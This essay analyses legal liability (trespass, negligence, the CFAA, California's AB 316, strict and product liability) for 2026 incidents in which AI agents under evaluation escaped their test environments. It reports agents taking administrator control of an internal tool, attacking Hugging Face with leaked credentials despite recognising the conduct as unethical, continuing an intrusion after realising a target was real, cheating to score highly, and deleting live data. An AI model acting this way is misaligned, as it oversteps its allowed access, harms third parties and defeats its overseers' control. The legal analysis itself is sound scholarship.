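These claims require a limited kind of intent. The defendant must have meant to touch the thing or been practically certain that she would, but she need not have known that it belonged to someone else. The Illinois hunters meant to shoot the animal in front of them. If a gun had gone off by accident while one of them climbed a fence, the dog's owner would have had to prove carelessness.

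The software company's engineer is in much the same position as the hunters. She wanted accounts in that database deleted, and the agent deleted them for her. She didn't pick out Brackett's account, but a court could say that anyone who orders software to delete whatever matches a description intends the resulting deletions.

This rule is harder to apply to the evaluators in the 2026 tests. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant to touch a real company's computers. If the court treats the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, no person intended the contact. If it attributes the agent's purpose to the evaluator, the contact was clearly intended, because Opus 4.7 set out to enter the site.

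If the law attributed Mythos 5's whole state of mind to a company, the company could answer a criminal charge by pointing to the model's belief that the internet was fake. In a trespass claim, the same attribution would work against the company, because the model's purpose would count as the necessary intent and its mistaken belief would be no defence.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the best-known case about automated software, Bidder's Edge used robots to search eBay's site up to 100,000 times a day and compare auction prices. A federal judge ordered the company to stop, although nobody there had chosen the individual searches. But Bidder's Edge had sent its robots to eBay on purpose. A victim of the 2026 tests would need a court to go further and find that the contact was intended even though the evaluator had never heard of the victim's computer.

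Being nearly certain that harm will occur, only because many tests are run, probably won't establish the required intent either. The Institute's newer *Restatement (Third)* suggests that practical certainty should count only when the harm threatens a particular person or a small group in one place, and an unidentified computer somewhere on the internet doesn't fit that description.

### From the agent's belief to the company's care

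Most victims would do better to sue for negligence. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect civil claims against AI companies to depend on whether the company was negligent. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo predicts that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they won't hold its makers liable without fault. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

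The victim has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and broke that duty, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind courts compensate. The agent's honest mistake does not rebut any of these points. It may even help the victim if the company's careless prompt caused it.

Victims may not need the reasoning transcript to prove a breach of duty. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. A hacked company could similarly argue that agents in a properly closed test don't end up in strangers' databases. That inference is strong against Anthropic and Irregular, who left a connection open, but weaker against OpenAI, whose agents got out through a previously unknown flaw that careful engineers can miss.

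The events between the agents' escape and their attack on Hugging Face are a problem for OpenAI. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the timeline in the complaint, much of which comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May through an internal software tool called Artifactory, and on 26 June they took administrator control of the tool. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents quickly built a new message board, and on 10 July they began using leaked credentials against Hugging Face.

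If that timeline is right, OpenAI had a chance to stop and look for the cause days before the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A company is liable in negligence if it misses a warning that a careful company would have noticed, and its position is worse if it saw the warning and ignored it.

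A defendant can be liable for negligence without having been able to foresee how the harm came about, as long as it could have foreseen that general kind of harm. A company that measures how well its model breaks into computers can foresee that the model might break into one it can reach. Anthropic could argue that nobody knew of the danger at the time, since the Claude intrusions all appear to predate 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. Its better argument is that it reasonably believed the model couldn't reach any computers it might break into. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on what Anthropic did to check.

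That argument is much harder to make after July. Independent Tribune reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access, so the same contractor's tests had gone wrong for at least two customers. OpenAI has told the California Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several advocacy groups filed on 12 November, also describes an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents make a break-in a good deal more foreseeable, except for the false police report, which adds little because it is a different sort of harm from hacking.

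### How much should a careful company spend?

Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless not to keep somebody aboard.

For the Claude tests, the invented loss per affected run was $50,000. Raising it to $500,000 to allow for investigators, repairs and lost business brings the expected loss to about $21 a run, or $3 million over the whole series. That total is 300 times the $10,000 cost of checking the network connection.

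But the calculation uses what Anthropic found afterwards, because the $3 million is the six affected runs multiplied by $500,000. A court has to use the estimate that a careful company would have made before the runs, when nobody had counted any intrusions. People find it hard to ignore an outcome they know about. In 1995, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers about a city that could pay for a drawbridge operator to guard against floods. Of those who considered the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should pay, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not paying.

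Whether hindsight changes the answer depends on the cost of the precaution. The table compares the single $10,000 check with a monitoring system that costs $5 a run, or about $705,000 for the series, on the assumption that either would have prevented every intrusion.

| Chance of an intrusion per run, as estimated beforehand | Expected loss per run | Expected loss over 141,006 runs | Network check ($10,000) | Monitoring ($705,000) |
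|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500, the rate Anthropic later found | $21 | $3 million | Careless to omit | Careless to omit |
| 1 in 235,000 | $2.13 | $300,000 | Careless to omit | Reasonable to omit |
| 1 in 2.35 million | 21 cents | $30,000 | Careless to omit | Reasonable to omit |
| 1 in 23.5 million | 2 cents | $3,000 | Reasonable to omit | Reasonable to omit |

So a defendant could still lose over the network check even if it showed that the risk looked a hundred times smaller beforehand, while a tenfold difference would be enough for it to win over monitoring. A victim's lawyer should therefore rely on the cheapest precaution that would have worked. This weakens the position of the evaluators in the Claude cases, because that precaution would have cost them very little.

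Counting $500,000 for each run probably overstates the loss, since four of the six runs hit the same company. The estimate could also be too low, because the July review missed the January intrusion and an average leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A one-in-a-billion chance per run of a $10 billion loss would add $10 to the expected loss of every run. Nobody knows whether one in a billion is close to right, and a jury would have no good way to find out.

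### Causation and purely financial loss

The victim must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. This is easy to show for the open connection, because a model that can't reach a company's server can't break into it. It is harder to show for the false prompt, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic could therefore argue that the model would have done the same whatever the prompt said about the internet.

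A defendant might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Courts sometimes accept that argument when a third person deliberately does something unexpected, but they usually reject it when the third person's act is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a shop open all night can't put all the blame on the burglar. An evaluator has an even weaker excuse if it left an agent connected to computers when the agent was built to break into them.

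The larger obstacle for many hacking victims is the economic loss rule, under which a careless defendant generally owes nothing to strangers who lose only money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court ruled against the businesses even though their losses were foreseeable. The court worried that if it allowed their claims, it would have no principled way to refuse claims from their suppliers, or from the suppliers' employees.

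A hacked company has a better case than those shops, because the intruder got into its own systems and few others have the same claim. But courts disagree about whether losing data counts as damage to property. If an agent deletes files or disables servers, the victim can at least argue that it does. If the agent only reads confidential records, the victim's losses are mostly investigators' fees and lost customers, which a court might well consider purely financial.

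The rule has exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose slow work had kept it closed, partly because the contractor knew whom the delay would hurt. An evaluator that knows nothing about the victim has no such relationship with it. Brackett does have such a relationship with the software company, but they also have a contract, and a court may hold Brackett to any limit on damages in that contract.

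People whose data the hacked company held could also sue, and they may have more success against that company than against the evaluator. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the personal details of a hospital group's employees. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim against the employer for purely financial loss because it had collected the data and stored it carelessly. So a company that an agent hacks by mistake might have to defend itself against its customers and employees while it decides whether to sue the evaluator.

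### Suing under the federal hacking statute

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss by reason of a violation" sue the violator. This claim avoids two of the difficulties above. The Act defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring the data, so the investigators' bill counts as loss. The economic loss rule does not bar the claim, because Congress created the claim by statute.

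The victim must fit the case into one of five categories. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which a hacked company can reach by paying for a few days of expert help. The others are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Brackett, which tests drinking water, might try the public health category if households relied on the lost results. Damage to ten or more computers can raise a criminal sentence but isn't one of the five categories. The firms that ran the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package would therefore have to show a loss, because the number of systems alone would not be enough.

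The harder requirement is proving a violation. Section 1030(g) gives a remedy only to victims of the Act's offences, so the victim must prove the same things as a prosecutor, including intentional access, though to a lower standard of proof. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the section allows damages on theories of "recklessness or foreseeability", but the victim would still have to prove intentional access. If no person meant to enter the victim's computer, the claim fails. And if the word "intentionally" also covers the lack of authorization, an honest belief in permission is a complete defence, even if the belief was foolish.

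Congress has also barred claims under section 1030(g) for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. It added the bar in 2001, two years after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2 billion in a CFAA suit over faulty disk controllers in its laptops. The bar would probably block a claim that Anthropic released the wrong version of Mythos 5 from training. A claim about the open connection is different because it concerns how people set up a test, not how they designed a product. The bar doesn't apply to negligence claims under state law.

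### What California's AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff alleges (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

The law leaves most other arguments open, so a company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that its conduct didn't cause the harm, or that others share the blame. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. If a claim requires that the company knew something, a court can't presume it did just because the company isn't allowed to blame its AI.

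AB 316's effect on a defence based on the agent's mistake is less clear. A company that says "our agent thought it was in a simulation" to blame the agent is making the argument the law forbids in slightly different words. But the law seems to allow the company to use the same fact to show that nobody could have predicted the break-in. That argument would be weak for an evaluator whose own prompt told the agent it was in a simulation.

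LASST's case against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, filed on 29 September, could become the first real test of the statute. CNBC described it as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and no court appears to have ruled on it yet.

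LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, which forbids a person to access a computer, or cause it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". The words "cause to be accessed" help LASST because they cover a company that never accessed the victim's computer itself. It may also help that the law says "knowingly and without permission" rather than "knowingly without permission", because a court could decide that the defendant must have known about the access but not that it lacked permission. On that reading, a mistake about permission would be no defence.

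But the claim still requires that somebody at OpenAI knew about the access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused it "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The best support for this is the restart on 7 July, which shows that staff knew something had gone wrong with Artifactory, but not that they knew agents would attack Hugging Face. There is little doubt about the agents' own knowledge. The complaint quotes METR's finding that some of them reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't attribute their knowledge to OpenAI.

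LASST has a further problem because it was not itself hacked. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop unlawful business practices if it has lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent about 200 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy. Even if that theory allows LASST to sue, AB 316 concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI may argue that lost staff time is not the harm its agents caused.

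LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents, which is mostly illegal already. Because of the word "knowingly", it might not cover an accident like Anthropic's, in which nobody noticed the connection.

### Other plaintiffs, and the one that hasn't sued

The state has an easier path because it doesn't have to show that it lost anything itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On that theory, what the agents believed hardly matters. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face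 attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI".

*California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each proven violation. The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If the judge counts one for each of the roughly 700 agents, the penalty would be $1.75 million. If the judge counts one for each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack, it would be $42.5 million. If the judge counts one for each victim, the penalty for the attack on Hugging Face would be $2,500.

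Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, asking a court to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. Whether the agents acted in good faith would matter even less in this case, because the groups argue that the companies can't reliably control what they build.

Hugging Face would have the strongest claim for damages, since its own servers were the target, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue. He had instead demanded that OpenAI publish the traces of what its agents did and give $100 million worth of computing power to Hugging Face's community for building cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. By late July, OpenAI had publicly committed to neither.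 Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, which leaves the specific reasons unclear.

In a negligence suit, OpenAI would be more exposed if an engineer had misconfigured the test than if its agents had escaped on their own, because the engineer's error is the carelessness that Hugging Face would need to prove. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI would owe more if the agents had escaped on their own, because a new kind of danger calls for a bigger response, but that may be true only of moral or public pressure. A lawsuit would also let Hugging Face demand the traces, which it can currently only request. If Hugging Face changes its mind about suing, it could still bring a CFAA claim until July 2028, because the Act allows two years from the attack or from discovering the damage.

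## Can a company be liable without any fault of its own?

A company whose AI agents escaped through an unknown software flaw has a reasonable defense to a negligence claim: careful engineers miss such flaws too. That defense fails under a rule that makes the company liable however careful it was. American law has three rules that come close to this. An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it does, and a manufacturer is liable for harm from its defective products. All three rules are older than AI agents, and none neatly fits an agent that mistakenly believes it is authorized.

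### If the agent were an employee

Suppose a nightclub bouncer throws out a customer he mistakes for a man the club has banned, and breaks the customer's wrist. The customer can sue the club even if it chose the bouncer carefully and trained him well. Under the rule of vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If the bouncer crosses the road to punch his former landlord, the club is not liable.

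A mistaken agent meets that test more easily than a rebellious one. Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems and Mythos 5 published its package because each was trying to win the exercise. Like the bouncer, they were doing the assigned job but were wrong about the target. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a contrasting example in which an agent assigned to buy party supplies gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine to count that fraud as part of the job.

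An agent's mistaken belief that it was authorized might help a company in a criminal case, but it would hurt the company here because it shows that the agent was still working on its task. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they were pursuing a high score, as the task required, but their cheating defeated OpenAI's purpose of measuring what they could do. OpenAI might still be liable, since courts often hold employers liable for employees who break the rules to get a job done.

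The larger obstacle is that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and only someone with legal duties can commit one. The bouncer committed a battery, but a machine that did the same thing would not have, because the law of battery doesn't apply to machines. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, expect a liability gap to open as companies replace employees with systems that cannot commit a tort. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is more optimistic and counts *respondeat superior* among the old doctrines that AI has not displaced.

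The law professor Gabriel Weil treats vicarious liability as unavailable for now. He left it out when he listed the claims typically open to people harmed by AI in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) illustrates the resulting gap in liability with a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides what it has done. Even a careful user would not have noticed, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken.

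Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to fill the gap. It would make the developer liable if the agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Where the tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind a jury would infer from the same behavior in a human. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

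Under such a law, an agent's mistake would help the developer against a claim of fraud, because a human who believes what he says does not commit fraud, but not against a claim for trespass or conversion, where an honest mistake is no defence. Brackett might still lose against the developer, because a careful engineer could have foreseen that a customer's name might contain the word "test". Brackett would then have to sue the software company for negligence.

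### Would it help to give agents legal duties?

A more radical proposal, made in LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, is to impose real legal duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. An agent could then commit a tort, and the ordinary rule for employers would apply. The author also co-wrote "Law-Following AI", which argues that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law. The author admits that this is currently a bit like saying that cows should follow the law, because no law applies to AI agents. Another solution is a legal fiction that treats an agent as breaking the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it, but the author prefers real duties.

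The main argument for real duties is that agents may soon act in ways no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once, delegating work to copies of themselves, or erasing their own memories. Jurors would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The comparison is even harder when agents make mistakes. If 700 copies attack a company and one of them works out that the target is off limits, no human's belief corresponds to theirs.

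If agents had real duties, a legislature could also write rules just for them. It might require an agent to find out who owns a server before breaking into it. An agent that skipped the check would break the rule even if it sincerely thought the server was simulated. But several states have been moving the other way by denying AI systems personhood. An agent could have a duty without rights and still not be a person, though courts in those states would probably want the legislature to say so. The agent would also have no money, so the duty would matter to a victim only because some company had to pay for the breach.

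Ramakrishnan co-wrote "Law-Following AI", but he opposes using vicarious liability as the main rule for developers because it makes the court examine the model's conduct instead of the company's. He imagines a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, is told that it is, and is poisoned. If the model made the answer up, a court might find the model negligent. But if the model took the answer from a faulty database, it may have acted reasonably, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability even though it had supplied the database.

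A false test prompt is like that faulty database. The more reasonable it was for the model to believe it was offline, the weaker the case that the model was negligent, even though the company supplied the misleading prompt. An evaluator could therefore reduce its risk of liability by making the simulation more convincing instead of disconnecting the model from the network, as it should. The victim would do better to sue the company for its own negligence.

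Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability would fill one gap, since ordinary negligence law rarely compensates strangers who lose only money. He would instead fill it with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. One of his examples is an agent that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on an investigation. Tort law currently gives that company no remedy, and he suggests that a court could borrow the substance of the CFAA to create one.

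If an agent mistakenly believed it was authorized, a court would have to decide how much of the CFAA to borrow in defining the new duty. If a human with the same honest belief would have committed no offence, the developer could argue that the duty doesn't cover what its agent did. A court could avoid that result by borrowing only the rule against entering other people's computers without permission, without the requirement of intent.

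### Is testing a hacking agent like blasting with dynamite?

A firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbours' broken windows however carefully it placed the charges. Courts impose this liability without fault for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous". The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for courts to weigh: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. The Restatement (Third) requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

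Under this rule, liability would not depend on Mythos 5's belief that the internet was fake or Anthropic's belief that the connection was closed. Similarly, a blaster who honestly thought the valley was empty must still pay for the cottage he hit. A victim would need the transcript only to show that the agent had caused the harm.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI models to blasting and to keeping a tiger. His main complaint about negligence is that courts apply it too narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts in AI cases to check whether the company used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

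On the second requirement, Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. The dispute would therefore be about how much risk remains after reasonable care. He told AXRP that courts could extend the doctrine to some AI systems without departing radically from existing law, but probably wouldn't by default.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, applied the argument to OpenAI's breaches in late July. He contends that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not data theft or financial loss, but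 he can imagine it expanding, especially where a cyber risk leads to physical harm. An agent that shut down a real hospital's ventilators because it mistook them for props would be such a case, but nothing like that happened in the 2026 incidents.

Those incidents are also mixed evidence that care can't remove the risk. Blasting rock always shakes the ground, but an evaluator can run a hacking test on machines with no route to the internet. The Claude models got out through a connection that somebody could have closed. OpenAI's case supports Porcaro more because the agents broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, though OpenAI restarted the tests after finding part of the problem.

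A victim's lawyer should therefore define the activity narrowly, as running a powerful hacking agent with its safeguards off. Few organisations do that, and the danger is obvious. This definition would not help Brackett, because letting an agent tidy up a customer database is neither rare nor usually very dangerous.

Ramakrishnan raises two further legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. This limit doesn't help an evaluator, which uses the agent itself. He also argues that dangerous capabilities will spread to more developers, so the activity will become common. This objection gets stronger as the danger the rule is meant to control grows.

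### The case for keeping negligence

Even if a legislature removed those obstacles, Ramakrishnan would mostly keep negligence. He argues that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, although it can't charge for all the good it does. A test that reveals a dangerous capability helps people who will never pay the evaluator, and an evaluator that had to pay for every accident might run fewer tests. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could work out the right subsidy for each use of such a general technology. The worry seems modest for hacking tests, since an evaluator could avoid most of the liability by disconnecting the machines.

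The two also disagree about how far negligence reaches. In a manuscript from July 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite such a risk can itself be careless. He cites the British judge Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 case that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan searched for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

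Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for test accidents. A jury doesn't need to understand why Mythos 5 formed a false belief to conclude that nobody should have run it with an open connection. Weil's argument is stronger against a company that took the same precautions as other careful companies and still lost control of its agent.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule for victims who lack the evidence or the experts to prove carelessness. A plaintiff could get to a jury just by showing that the model had clearly misbehaved. He offers two definitions of misbehaviour. The first covers conduct that would be seriously unlawful in a human, so a company could point to the agent's honest belief that it was authorized. The second covers conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The agent's belief would not help the company there, because strangers expect an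 agent under test to stay out of their computers, whatever it believes about them.

### What changes once the agent is on the market?

Product liability is the third rule, and it fits the 2026 tests worst. It applies to a business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product, and nobody sold the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan uses that escape as an example of harm that product liability doesn't cover. He thinks it also doesn't apply when a developer gives a trusted outsider a copy of a model to test. The hacking exercise is a better candidate for product liability than the model, since Irregular supplied the exercise to customers and it wrongly pointed to a real company's domain. But a court might well treat a specially built test as a service, to which ordinary negligence applies.

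Suppose instead that a security firm buys a hacking agent to test its clients' networks, and the agent enters a stranger's server because it mistakes the server for a client's. The stranger can sue even though it bought nothing, because product liability now protects bystanders too. But it would first have to show that software is a product. A federal trial judge in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot is a product, but according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled the question for software.

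The stranger would then have to identify a defect. Liability really is strict for manufacturing defects, which make one item differ from others of the same design. Weil's example is a company that ships a copy of a model with the wrong weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An agent that misjudges its situation usually works the same way as every other copy, so the claim would have to be about its design.

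A mistaken belief may be an excuse in criminal law, but an agent's tendency to form one can count as a defect in a design claim. A car whose speedometer shows 40 when the car is doing 60 is badly designed, and an agent that readily decides that real companies are fictional has a comparable fault. Many courts decide such claims by comparing the design's risks with its benefits and asking whether a safer alternative was available. California's standard jury instruction favors victims, because once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

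Weil thinks this test works much like negligence, and that victims will struggle to identify a safer design when nobody knows how to build a safe system. Anthropic's disclosures may have made this easier. A victim could point to the version of Mythos 5 that had learned where to stop but that Anthropic did not choose. Anthropic could answer that employees found that version less usable, which counts as a disadvantage of the alternative. Mythos 5.1 behaved better, but it is weaker evidence because it came later, and the California instruction concerns what was feasible at the time of manufacture.

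Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as a consumer would expect, which can disadvantage bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser they said was used in the bomb. They lost that claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The buyer of a hacking agent may likewise expect it to be aggressive, so a stranger whose server it enters could also lose under this test.

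A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn. If the developer knew that its agent sometimes confused live accounts with test ones, a warning to the software company might have saved Brackett's results. A warning protects a stranger less, because the stranger never sees it and has to rely on the buyer to act on it. Brackett would also have to persuade the court that lost data counts as damage to property.

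### Which rule makes companies careful, and which makes them talk?

Strict liability gives a large company good reason to be careful about ordinary break-ins, because the company pays the full cost and can afford to. Product liability gives a company reason to be careful only with the products it sells, not with those it tests in private. Vicarious liability encourages a company to improve its agent's judgment, sometimes instead of improving the safeguards around the agent.

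The comparison changes if an accident could bankrupt the company, for instance if an agent mistook a real power grid for a mock one. In Ramakrishnan's example, a disaster would cost $200 billion, and the developer, which owns $5 billion, can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the expected loss from a disaster.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected total for a company that is always liable | Expected total for society |
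|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but a strictly liable company would choose the basic one because it can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule gives the company an incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his numbers the incentive is strong enough only for the advanced one. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster, which is better than the $60 million it would face with the basic one. If the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would be better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

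Weil would deal with bankruptcy by making companies pay punitive damages for near misses. If an agent did modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the company would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked. For example, if one in 100,000 break-ins of a certain kind would cause $10 billion of damage, the company would pay an extra $100,000 for each one that didn't. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to do this on their own, because they currently reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness.

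Each of these rules also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so they might never have sued if Anthropic had not told them. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $500,000, and the victim has a 10% chance of tracing it without help. Under strict liability, telling the victim costs the company $500,000, while staying silent costs it $50,000 on average. If the victim also had to prove negligence and had a 40% chance of succeeding, the average costs would be $200,000 and $20,000. Silence therefore saves the company $450,000 under strict liability but only $180,000 under negligence.

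Negligence has its own drawback, because a company's internal warnings can prove that it knew of the danger. Product liability makes it risky to publish comparisons between models, since a lower rate of harm in one model suggests that a safer design was possible for another. Under strict liability, victims have less need of such evidence to win, though the evidence can still increase the damages. But lawsuits would then reveal less of it, because victims wouldn't need to find out what the company had done wrong.

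Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause. In the example above, multiplying the damages for a concealed break-in by ten would make concealment as expensive as disclosure under either rule. He doubts that any such adjustment would be enough for the most dangerous systems, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, with independent experts or officials checking that they do.

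## How would responsibility be divided among developer, evaluator and deployer?

More than one company may have helped cause the same break-in. When the victim sues for negligence, the jury usually assigns each careless party a percentage of the fault, but has no formula for setting the percentages. The most useful guide is what each party controlled, because a party can only be careless about things it could have done differently.

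| Decision | Claude tests at Irregular | AISI test | A business using an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | Anthropic wrote the prompt; Irregular wrote the scenario | AISI | The user |
| Connecting the network | Open through a misunderstanding between the two companies | AISI opened it on purpose | The deployer |
| Removing safeguards | Anthropic left off its misuse filters | AISI switched them off, as the developers' trusted partner | The developer sets them; the deployer may loosen them |
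| Watching the run | Nobody in real time | General security monitoring only | The deployer, if anybody |
| Stopping the run | Anthropic, and perhaps Irregular | AISI | The user or the deployer |

Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack would be divided among fewer parties. In its complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny, LASST calls OpenAI "both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm", and OpenAI also ran the test.

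### A laboratory and its contractor misunderstand each other

Irregular could argue that Anthropic's prompt was false because it said the Claude models had no internet access. Anthropic could reply that the prompt would have been true if Irregular's machines had been offline. The false belief required both Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's internet connection, so a rule that blames whoever created the belief doesn't settle which company is responsible.

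A more useful question is what each company could easily have checked. Anthropic lists precautions that would have helped: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live, and reading more of the transcripts. It says both companies missed some of them. It also says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that describes how its engineers review accidents, and a court would be unlikely to read it as a promise to pay.

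Anthropic would probably bear the larger share overall, because it trained the models, ran them without filters and wrote the prompt. The split could vary by incident. Irregular gave its fictional target the name of a real company, which is how Opus 4.7 found its victim, so Irregular's share should be higher there. In the January incident, a bug in Anthropic's own software kept the model from quitting, which is a reason to increase Anthropic's share.

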